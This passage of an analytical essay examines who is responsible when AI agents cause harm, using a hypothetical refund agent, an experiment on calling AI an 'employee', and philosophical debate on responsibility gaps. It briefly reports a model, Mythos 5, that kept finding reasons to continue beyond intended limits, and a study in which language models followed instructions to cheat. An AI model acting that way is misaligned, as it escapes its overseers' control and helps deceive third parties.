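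The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* plays down the models' role and attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since the same partner had built all the tests. This is a fair account of the common cause, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to continue, and fixing the partner's settings would not have revealed this behaviour.

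When a company blames a failure on its system's "autonomous behaviour", it obscures the human decisions about training and permissions. Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" causes confusion because engineers use it to mean working without step-by-step direction, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it to mean governing oneself by principles one has endorsed. Anthropic largely avoided obscuring its own role. It described faults in the models' conduct in order to repair them, acknowledged that its own training choice had probably contributed, and had already announced in July that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

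### What the retailer can truthfully say

After six good months, the retailer could truthfully say that the refund agent has learned responsibility, if "responsibility" means that the agent now checks ambiguous tracking records, stops when a night looks unusual and reports its own errors accurately. Training can improve these behaviours, and the retailer can test them, preferably on nights like the one with the coffee machines.

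The claim would be false if it meant that the agent now answers for the refunds. Nothing in the six months has shown that the agent's explanations give its own reasons, and it has nothing to lose if those reasons are bad. A future system with a lasting memory and a settled character might have a better case for being answerable. Children also learn from feedback, which suggests that learning this way would not disqualify it. But a run of correct refunds would not be evidence that a system is answerable, because a system with no reasons of its own could produce the same run. In the meantime, the operations director should remain the person named as responsible for the refund limit.

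## What changes when people treat an AI system as responsible

Calling the refund agent "responsible" does no harm unless the service manager then starts to skim the morning summaries because refunds now seem to be the agent's job. One experiment comes close to testing whether managers do this.

### Documents from ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). Wiles is at Boston University, and the co-authors work for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. Of the managers surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The paper illustrates the practice with an invented finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It processes invoices but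 cannot release a payment until a human manager signs off.

About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for a review task. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents.

The researchers varied only the stated origin of the documents, which they assigned at random. They told one group that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that "ALEX-3, your AI employee" had drafted them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had drafted them. Both ALEX-3 and Alex reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart.

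The main measure of careful review was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which contain errors. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47. A manager who caught all 20 errors by flagging 200 passages would have perfect recall, but precision would be only 0.10 and F1 about 0.18. A high F1 therefore requires finding most of the errors without flagging many correct passages.

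The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly all said yes when they had nothing to lose, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders, the AI system and anyone else.

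Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The estimated change in F1 was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average fall in accuracy is unlikely.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose own organisations already list AI agents on their charts.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with AI employee |
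|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | about 0 | 37% | −7 points |
| Requested a review at a possible cost | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability given to self | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Given 20 errors, managers in this subgroup would catch about seven when they thought a tool had written the documents and about six when they thought ALEX-3, the AI employee, had. There was no comparable drop among managers who thought a human employee, Alex, had written them. Something about an AI employee might therefore make managers careless, since supervising an employee does not seem to do so in general.

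### How far to trust the subgroup

Researchers who find no average effect can usually divide their sample in many ways, such as by age, industry or seniority. If a treatment does nothing and they try 20 unrelated divisions, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is about 64%. Wiles and colleagues had a reason to choose this division, since a job title should carry more weight where the organisation already takes such titles seriously. They state that they registered their outcomes in advance, but do not say whether they registered the division.

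The subgroup is also small. If the 23% from the survey held among the 813, it contained just under 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. Estimates from groups of this size are noisy, and the statistically significant ones tend to exaggerate the true effect. The evidence that the label worked differently in the two kinds of organisation is strongest for review requests and reasonable for F1. For accountability, the difference is significant only at the looser 10% level.

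The researchers did not randomly assign managers to organisations with agents on their charts. These organisations were larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers were more junior. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could produce the same pattern, and none did. They report no such check for seniority. Within the subgroup, the label was assigned at random, so the main doubt is whether the charts are the reason it had an effect there.

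The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were told that it had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents itself. They could reasonably infer that ALEX-3 had a track record, or that the documents now belonged to someone else. The result is evidence about presenting an AI system as the holder of a role. None of the descriptions called the system responsible, so the result doesn't directly test the claim that an agent has "learned responsibility". It seems fairly safe to suspect that such a claim would have an effect, but not to estimate its size from this result.

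The extra requests for review may often have been justified, because most managers in the experiment caught fewer than half of the errors, and under the ticket rules those managers were right to ask for another reviewer. In this subgroup, the AI-employee label improved the match between managers' requests and their performance by about 17 percentage points. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles as saying that managers were "kicking it down the road", but a manager who has reviewed badly does better to ask for help than to sign. The request still takes a colleague's time, and in a real company the colleague might assume that the manager had already checked.

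### The 18% figure

The study's better-known figure is slightly larger. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues reported in the Harvard Business Review article *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. BCG's summary of the article attributes this figure to a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup. But it lists the figure next to the 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability, which come from the subgroup, so the 18% figure very probably does too.

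The March draft of the paper gives 16%, which is the fall in F1 as a proportion of 0.44. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, from 37% to 30%. An article about "fewer errors" would naturally use the share caught, and a small revision to the analysis could turn 19% into 18%, though this is a guess. The abstract for Wiles's April talk, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), also gives 16%. So does the July version of the paper, now subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, according to HRD.

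The difference of two percentage points hardly matters, but leaving out the subgroup does. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, first published in MIT Technology Review, O’Donnell (2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors, as if this were true of the managers in general. For the average manager in the study, the fall was about zero. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, gives this null result before the subgroup result, and HRD in effect does the same.

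Rogelberg (2026) also writes in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that participants given an AI employee were more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how their company would use AI. But in the March draft, the "employee" label had no effect on worry about jobs. The survey found more worry and less trust among managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate, but this is a correlation, and those workplaces may differ in other ways. The label also did not make managers keener to adopt AI, though about 90% were already keen, which left little room for an increase.

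### Accountability that nobody can enforce

When the AI system was labelled an AI employee, managers in the subgroup gave it about 27% of the accountability for the documents. A company can't hold the system to account for that share. It can discipline a manager or end a contract with a supplier, but it can only change or switch off an agent. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible. One manager they interviewed said of the AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass describes another manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. When there are errors, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

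"Why did Kevin do that?" is a good question if it leads somebody to the logs, but not if people settle on Kevin as the answer and stop investigating. After the loss on the coffee machines, the retailer's board will question the service manager and the operations director, whatever either of them believed about the agent. If the manager thought refunds were the agent's responsibility, that belief would have made the loss more likely and would not protect the manager from the consequences.

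This can happen even when the manager is neither lazy nor confused. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the choice between doing a task, delegating it and delegating it with a check as a decision about effort and results. The same approach can be applied to perceived accountability. Suppose a check costs £23 of a manager's time and lowers the chance of a £1,000 error by five percentage points. The check saves the company £50 on average, so it is worth making. A manager who expects to bear 51% of the loss puts their own benefit at £25.50 and checks, while one who expects to bear 42% puts it at £21 and doesn't. These percentages are the shares of accountability that subgroup managers gave themselves under the two labels. Managers' pay doesn't follow these shares so closely, but a modest change in who seems responsible can be enough to change a decision that was already close.

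Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every agent with a human owner, setting minimum standards for review, and designing requests for further review so that they do not replace the first check. Kropp, a co-author, told Fortune that the team does not object to naming agents or putting them on charts, as long as companies manage the change in behaviour that follows.

Naming an owner helps only if the owner has some control over the agent. In a 2026 IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported by CIO Dive, two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they are held accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. IBM sells AI services, and executives may not be neutral judges of their own burdens. Still, a company that responded to the accountability wedge by simply naming an owner for each agent could put many more people in this position.

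Other companies have the opposite problem. According to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, a third of 2,025 office workers surveyed by the software company Asana in 2025 did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. Startups Magazine reports that Asana advises companies to treat agents as teammates rather than tools. In practice, Asana means defining what each agent does, measuring its accuracy and training staff to use it. Wiles would presumably welcome all three measures, even though the advice to treat agents as teammates seems to contradict Wiles's own. A company can adopt them without calling the agent a teammate, and the subgroup result gives it some reason to avoid the word.

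### Delegation without a job title

People can also behave worse when they delegate to software that nobody has called an employee. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues showed this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine and instructed it by writing an explicit rule for each roll, choosing the data it would learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

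When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest if they gave it explicit rules, but only 12% to 16% were if they gave it a general goal. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to spell out a lie such as "if the die shows one, report six". In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to human agents or to language models, and the models carried out instructions to cheat much more often than the humans did.

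These experiments suggest that how people delegate can matter more than what they call the delegate, although the experiments did not test whether participants thought the machine was responsible. An operations director who tells a refund agent to "keep complaints down" has not asked it to break the ten-day rule, and may find it easier to give that instruction than to write down the refunds that will result.

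Saying that they accept responsibility may also do little to change how people behave. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of what makes drivers willing to take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency, meaning their feeling of being in control, had no significant influence on whether they intended to intervene when something went wrong. Those who trusted the system more were also less likely to keep track of the situation around them. The study measured intentions rather than driving, but it is a reason not to read too much into the 100 points that Wiles's managers shared out, since a manager could keep all 100 and still skim the documents.

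### Whom managers would blame

Managers who agree that an AI system cannot answer for an error may still disagree about who should. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a "consequential" error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter chose the employee using the system, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and about a quarter chose the risk team. Roughly one in ten chose the vendor, and about as many did not know.

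Some of this disagreement may come from the word "responsible". A respondent who named the employee may have meant the person who caused the error, while one who named the manager may have meant the person whose job was to prevent it. Both could be right about the same case. The disagreement would be more worrying inside a single company. If the employee expects the risk team to answer for an agent, and the risk team expects the employee's manager to, each has a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

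Entrepreneur also relays two incidents described by an executive at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees and so benefits from such stories. At a large American retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails and made a mistake in the instructions. The system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, a marketing employee's faulty prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

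In both cases an employee wrote the faulty instruction, which matches the survey answer "the employee". But somebody also let one person's untested instruction reach 18,000 customers, and nobody stopped it for hours. People answering a general survey question don't have such details to consider. They also have no job to protect, no lawyer advising them and no angry customers, all of which can affect whom people blame after a real error.

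The participants in Wiles's experiment had never worked with ALEX-3 and were reviewing drafts that no one would use. A manager who had spent six months with a real agent might have learned to distrust it, or might have stopped reading its work. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same teams before and after their company gave an agent a job title, and compare how many of the agent's errors the teams missed.

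## Whether an act nobody foresaw leaves nobody responsible

A marketing employee's faulty prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off. But an agent can do damage even when everyone around it has done their job reasonably well. Some philosophers conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for the damage.

### The argument from control and foresight

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines, whose operators learn from a manual what the machine will do and so take over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

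No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find the faulty line. But a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A system that keeps learning in use has to make mistakes to improve. An agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not hear of a fault until much later. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery and that nobody could have predicted what it would do.

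Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar result by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it has since learned to make its own choices, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because he did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, and Sparrow does not expect such a machine in the foreseeable future.

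The two papers share an argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and enough knowledge of it.
2. Some of what a learning system does is beyond the control and foresight of everyone who built or used it.
3. The system is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that results.

Matthias thinks we cannot do without machines whose actions nobody can fully predict, so morality and law will have to adapt. But Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using autonomous weapons would be wrong if nobody is responsible for the deaths they cause.

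In the refund case, the software firm could read all of the agent's instructions, but it could not tell from the model's weights how the agent would treat "held at a depot". The operations director knew less than the firm, and the service manager was asleep. If the agent is not responsible either, the argument implies that nobody is responsible for the £95,000.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can control a harm without foreseeing the act that causes it. A £5,000 limit on the night's total spending would have stopped the agent after 26 coffee machines, whether the cause was a misread notice or a fraud.

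Sparrow's version of the responsibility gap may not apply to the refund agent. He accepts that if autonomy merely makes a weapon unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gave the order remains responsible even if a shell lands off target. He sees a gap only when a machine really chooses for itself, and an agent that misreads a depot notice is much more like a shell that misses its target.

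### Choosing to deploy

Somebody chose to put the agent to work, even though nobody chose the 500 refunds. Himmelreich (2019) objects that the gap argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do unwarranted harm. A commander who decides whether to send the weapon in can affect whether the harm occurs, even without picking the target. Himmelreich takes this as a step towards the more general view that superiors can be responsible because they are in command, which would cover an operations director. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also think our everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate for dealing with these machines. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, draws on the chain of command, which already spreads responsibility across several ranks.

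A defender of a responsibility gap can reply that the director controlled the deployment but did not know what it would lead to. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the idea that statistical knowledge would be enough, on the grounds that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will not fail.

That seems wrong about responsibility, which rarely requires a guarantee. Suppose testing suggests a 1 in 500 chance on any night that the agent will misread a whole consignment. The chance of at least one such night in a year is

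1 − (499/500)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52

The director can know that it is slightly more likely than not to happen within the year, though not on which night. Someone who knew this and set no limit on the total could hardly offer ignorance of the date as an excuse.

The reply is more persuasive when the known risk was small and the precautions were sensible. In that case the director controlled the decision to deploy, but it was a good decision, and it seems unfair to blame them for how it turned out. Sparrow has the same worry about officers who might be punished for things they could not control.

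Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. A company could ask a director to do this for an agent. People would then know whom to approach after a failure, but the director would have no more control than before, and an employee may find it hard to refuse.

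### Whether machines add anything new

Others doubt that machines create a distinct responsibility gap. The philosopher Daniel Tigard is the best known for denying it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, points out that human decisions in war have always been opaque, because people act on poor information, faulty memory and fear. An AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. The institute argues that this record supplies the evidence needed to hold a commander to account.

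Good records help, but the gap argument does not depend on missing evidence. A perfect log of the refund night might show that nobody could have expected the mistake. DKI APCSS itself says the ethical problem with AI is that its behaviour may not be predictable enough, which again raises the question of whether anyone could have foreseen the act.

The comparison with people is more useful against the second premise. A retailer that hires a refund clerk does not control or foresee everything the clerk does, and nobody says this leaves a gap in responsibility. But the clerk can answer for their mistakes. The agent's case is new because the retailer has given a task with some discretion to something that probably cannot answer for how it uses that discretion.

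Medsker and Virmani describe an "accountability vacuum" around AI agents, which they trace to causes spread over many actors, machines that act faster than people can intervene, and legal and ethical norms that do not fit. They also insist that human decisions lie behind an agent's "autonomous behaviour", so on their account many people should answer for what an agent does, but there are too few ways to make them do so. Matthias has moved in a similar direction, and the Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

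### Blame, explanation and punishment

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* builds on the work of Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. There is a culpability gap when nobody deserves blame, and a moral accountability gap when nobody can explain to others what happened and why. There is a public accountability gap when public bodies cannot give citizens such an explanation. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who should prevent it do not recognise their duties or cannot carry them out.

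A remedy for one of these may not help with another. Better logs would help the retailer explain the refunds to its customers, and with written duties the manager would know what "supervise the agent" means, but neither would make anyone culpable for a mistake they could not have prevented. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, whom the same paper follows on this point, would rather close a "control gap" by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable than look for someone to blame.

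John Danaher worries that after a serious harm people want somebody punished, but if a robot did the harm, there may be nobody who deserves it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* states the corresponding objection to military robots, that no programmer, commander or machine would be appropriate to punish. This is a serious matter after a massacre, but after the refunds, the overdrawn customers probably want their bank charges back more than they want anyone punished. Inside a company, the greater danger is that the board will feel it must punish somebody and choose the service manager.

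Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, observes that the lack of a responsible person is not always a problem. For example, nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody needs to be. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a survey chapter, likewise argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem, and adds that autonomous systems do not necessarily create one.

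Matthias's own first example supports them. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute radio delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost, and he sees nothing wrong with this. The refunds are different because they harmed particular customers, who can reasonably ask the retailer what happened even if no one deserves blame.

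### Answering without fault

Kiener develops this idea with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but a driver who said that the death had nothing to do with them would seem callous. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and the driver owes them a reply, even if it is only that the driver took care, that the accident was beyond their control, and that they are sorry.

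In Kiener's view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they meet two conditions:

1. They caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. They already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law. Strict answerability creates only a duty to give an account, whereas strict liability can lead to a conviction or an order to pay. A person who took care can avoid blame by showing that they did.

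John Gardner provides the supporting argument that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but could not, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way or at least apologise. The lorry driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone and did everything that could reasonably be expected, but the child still died. Kiener thinks that answering the parents is part of the next best thing the driver can still do. Gardner also argues in *Strict Liability in Private Law* that if acting can leave us morally bound to offer a justification or excuse, then even blameless acts can have unwelcome moral consequences.

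Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The parents have a right to demand an account of the driver's conduct but not of a passer-by's, and Kiener's two conditions explain why. A sceptic could say that the driver owes the parents only ordinary kindness, but that would not explain the difference, because a passer-by could offer kindness too.

### The chance to take precautions

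The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects this conclusion. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. To be answerable for a harm, they must either stand by their reason for acting or have grounds to change how they make decisions. The lorry driver never saw a reason to hit a child and has no habit to correct, so Shoemaker says the driver is not answerable.

He also argues that a person must have access to the reasons against an act to answer for it. Access requires both the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so in the situation. The driver had no such opportunity, and neither did anyone at the retailer at two in the morning.

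Kiener replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity, a distinction that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adopts for AI agents. One is the chance to notice and respond to a reason at the moment of action, and the other is the earlier chance to take precautions against a type of harm. A director who limits the night's refunds because wrong payments hurt people is already responding to the reasons against wrong payments. So anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm has had an opportunity to respond, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular case.

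Shoemaker could reply that this makes the director answerable for the precautions but not for the refunds. I don't think the difference matters much inside a company, where explaining the refunds largely means explaining the precautions.

It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the type of harm. If it is "paying customers money we do not owe them", the director had many chances to guard against it. If it is "refunding coffee machines that a courier is holding at a depot", the director may have had none. If it is "any harm to a customer", the director is responsible for almost everything. Kiener ties the description to a person's role, which works well for drivers and collisions, and also works for an agent that only issues refunds. The types of harm are much less obvious for a general office agent with access to email, files and payments, so the deploying organisation would have to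 specify them.

### Why responsibility is not a pie

In Kiener's view, the software firm has no less to answer for once the director has accepted that they must answer for the refunds. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet alone would have killed, neither can use the other as an excuse.

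Accidents involving AI more often have causes that do harm only in combination. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

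Sara Bernstein argues that each person's responsibility should be proportionate to their causal contribution. Kiener objects to her reasoning because partly causing an outcome is different from causing part of it. When tyres help cause a crash, there is no separate part of the crash that they caused. Kiener accepts that contributions may affect how strongly someone is obliged to answer and whom to ask first. But a person either is answerable or is not, and both Carol and Dan are.

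The refunds have the same structure, since they required both an unenforced ten-day rule and a missing limit on the total. The director has just as much to explain about the limit, however frankly the software firm explains the rule. The £95,000 is different, because each pound the firm pays reduces the retailer's loss by a pound. Thinking of responsibility as a pie to be divided is appealing largely because people treat responsibility as if it were compensation.

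Kiener's conditions exclude some people. Suppose the retailer had kept an old refund program in reserve that would have made the same payments if the agent had not. The person who wrote the old program would not have to answer for the refunds, because that program did nothing that night.

Even so, many people meet the conditions, including engineers, testers, interface designers, consultants and executives. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that this abundance is itself a problem, because it is impractical to demand an account from everyone and arbitrary to single out a few. One solution is for someone to take responsibility by declaring that they will answer for the act, so that others can fairly demand an account from them.

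This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque, but it is easier to justify if the person agrees only to give explanations, not to accept punishment for other people's mistakes, which is a lot to ask of an employee. Explaining an agent's limits and how the company chose them is a reasonable part of a director's job, provided that the director has the power to change those limits.

### A deployment with nothing wrong with it

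Suppose the retailer and the software firm had done everything well. Software enforces the ten-day rule, refunds stop at £5,000 a night, and a manager is on call. In hundreds of tests, the agent has detected when a courier's scanner was broken and held back the refunds. One night, a broken scanner makes it look as if 20 coffee machines have not moved for eleven days. The agent classes them as lost and refunds £3,800, and nobody can discover why it did not detect the fault. The machines arrive, the retailer charges the buyers again, and one buyer goes overdrawn.

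Matthias's argument implies that nobody is responsible. If there is no policy that anyone should revise, Shoemaker would presumably agree that nobody has anything to answer for. On Kiener's view, the operations director and the software firm both answer to the overdrawn customer, but neither deserves blame.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* sorts such cases by what went wrong. The person who delegates work to an agent, the "principal", sets in advance the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions for calling in a human. If these were sound and harm occurs anyway, the principal is answerable but not to blame. If the principal set or reviewed them negligently, the principal may be to blame. If they were sound but the system failed to follow them, the provider is answerable. The principal and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm, as they are here.

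Luck still matters under this account, because another retailer with identical settings but no broken scanner has nothing to explain. The paper accepts this as part of holding a role.

The director's answer would tell the overdrawn customer what precautions the retailer took, why they seemed sufficient and whether anything will change. The customer may not get much from this, and perhaps nothing should change. But the customer does not know that the deployment was flawless, and may find out only by asking. If the retailer had to answer only when it was at fault, it could refuse to explain anything until somebody proved fault, even though it holds most of the evidence. Kiener notes that answering often has this investigative role, and I find it the most convincing reason to require an answer even when there is no fault.

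Kiener goes further and suggests that a fair system of answering might make blame unnecessary, except where the answers reveal fault. That is plausible for refunds but harder to accept for the bombed soldiers in Sparrow's example. Their families might learn that everyone had followed a careful procedure and still feel that something was missing.

### Who pays, and who speaks for a company

Strict answerability does not determine who should bear the £3,800 or the customer's overdraft charge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* treats compensation as a separate question and says only that its account identifies people a claim could be made against. Of explaining what happened and paying for it, a retailer could do either without the other.

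The paper also covers only principals who are individual people, such as the professor with an AI secretary. It says the account needs further work before it can apply to institutions, or to several people who share oversight. The retailer is an institution, and so are most deployers.

If, as Porter and colleagues argue, a company's moral responsibility reduces to that of its members, the retailer's duty to answer would fall on the director and whoever else had a chance to take precautions. But sometimes only the company as a whole had that chance. Perhaps the warehouse staff knew that the courier's scanners were failing, the director knew how the refund rule worked, and nobody had the job of putting the two facts together. Each could then truthfully say that they had no opportunity to prevent the refunds.

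The director may also leave before the overdrawn customer complains. The successor would then have had no chance to guard against the refunds and so would not meet Kiener's conditions. If companies can be responsible in their own right, as List and Pettit believe, the retailer still owes the customer an answer, and the successor gives it on the retailer's behalf. Either way, the successor can answer the customer properly only if the old director wrote down the reasons for the limits.

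## How responsibility divides between designers and deploying organisations

The software firm and the retailer may each owe the overdrawn customer a full explanation. But someone has to prevent the next wrong refund, and that won't happen if each company leaves it to the other. They also have to settle who pays for the last one.

### The case for each side

Designers make choices that every customer inherits. The model developer's training largely determines how the agent interprets a phrase like "held at a depot", and the retailer cannot retrain the model. The software firm chooses the tools, writes the standing instructions and sets the defaults. If it delivers the agent without a nightly spending limit, many customers will run it without one. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that a US senator called for AI developers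 to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers.

Designers can reply that they don't know every use of what they sell. A florist whose largest order is £60 might use the same refund agent. The software firm doesn't know that one consignment contains 500 coffee machines, and the model developer may not know that its model handles refunds.

The deployer is better placed to know such things, because it chose the task, the data and the agent's powers. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies that use agents, says that deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes the head of the software company Archive360, who accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect but says a company can't give an agent access to its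 systems and then blame the vendor. Archive360 is itself a vendor, so it benefits from this division, but the argument has some merit. The retailer chose to let its agent pay refunds, and an agent that could only suggest them would have paid out nothing that night.

Deployers may have less control than this implies. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten people who work in AI governance or related fields at companies that are rapidly adding agents. It reports that regulators want deployers to be responsible, but practitioners find it hard to keep a human overseeing every agent. Some companies have thousands of agents, because employees without technical training can build their own with tools that need little programming. An employee who does this becomes a system provider, probably without noticing. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which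 sells AI governance software and so benefits from concern about overseeing agents.

### Four rules, applied to the refunds

These arguments rely on different rules for dividing responsibility. Four are worth comparing: control, knowledge, benefit and cheap prevention.

Under a rule of control, each party is responsible for what it could have changed. The software firm could have enforced the ten-day rule in code, and the retailer could have set a nightly limit on the total. This rule is a natural starting point, but a party may be unable to use the control it formally has. If the nightly limit was in a menu that nobody had explained, the retailer had less control than the existence of the setting suggests.

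Under a rule of knowledge, each party is responsible for the dangers it knew about or should have discovered. The software firm knew that nothing enforced the ten-day rule, and the retailer knew its stock and its courier. For rare failures, the software firm is often in the better position because it can learn from all its customers. Suppose again that the agent has a 1 in 500 chance each night of misreading a whole consignment. A single retailer would wait 500 nights on average to see one such error. A firm with 100 such customers would learn of one about every five nights, if the customers reported them. It could then warn the retailer, which would know of the danger too. The rule has to include what a party should have discovered, or a firm could reduce its responsibility by not collecting error reports.

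Under a rule of benefit, those who gain from the agent bear its losses in proportion to their gains. Suppose the agent saves the retailer £60,000 a year in staff time and the retailer pays the software firm £12,000 a year for it. The retailer gains £48,000 and the firm gains £12,000, ignoring the firm's own costs, so the retailer would bear £76,000 of the £95,000 loss and the firm £19,000. This prevents a company from keeping the savings from an agent while leaving others with the losses, which seems unfair. However, the split would be the same if a bug in the firm's code had caused double payments to every customer. The rule is reasonable for sharing a loss that nobody could have prevented, but it doesn't help establish who was at fault.

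The last rule assigns responsibility to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose that setting a nightly limit of £5,000 costs £50 of the operations director's time and would have cut the loss to £4,940. Enforcing the ten-day rule in code costs £1,000 of an engineer's time and would have prevented the loss altogether. The software firm has to write the code only once, so spread over 100 customers it costs £10 each, less than the retailer's £50.

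Both precautions are worth their cost because they guard against different problems. The ten-day rule would not stop a fraud, but a nightly limit would at least contain one. The model developer could try to train its model to read every courier's notices correctly, but that would cost far more and might not work.

| Rule | The unenforced ten-day rule | The missing limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
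| Control | Software firm | Retailer |
| Knowledge | Software firm | Retailer if the setup guide gave a warning, otherwise mainly the software firm |
| Benefit | Mostly the retailer | Mostly the retailer |
| Cheap prevention | Software firm | Retailer, or the software firm if it can set a default for every customer |

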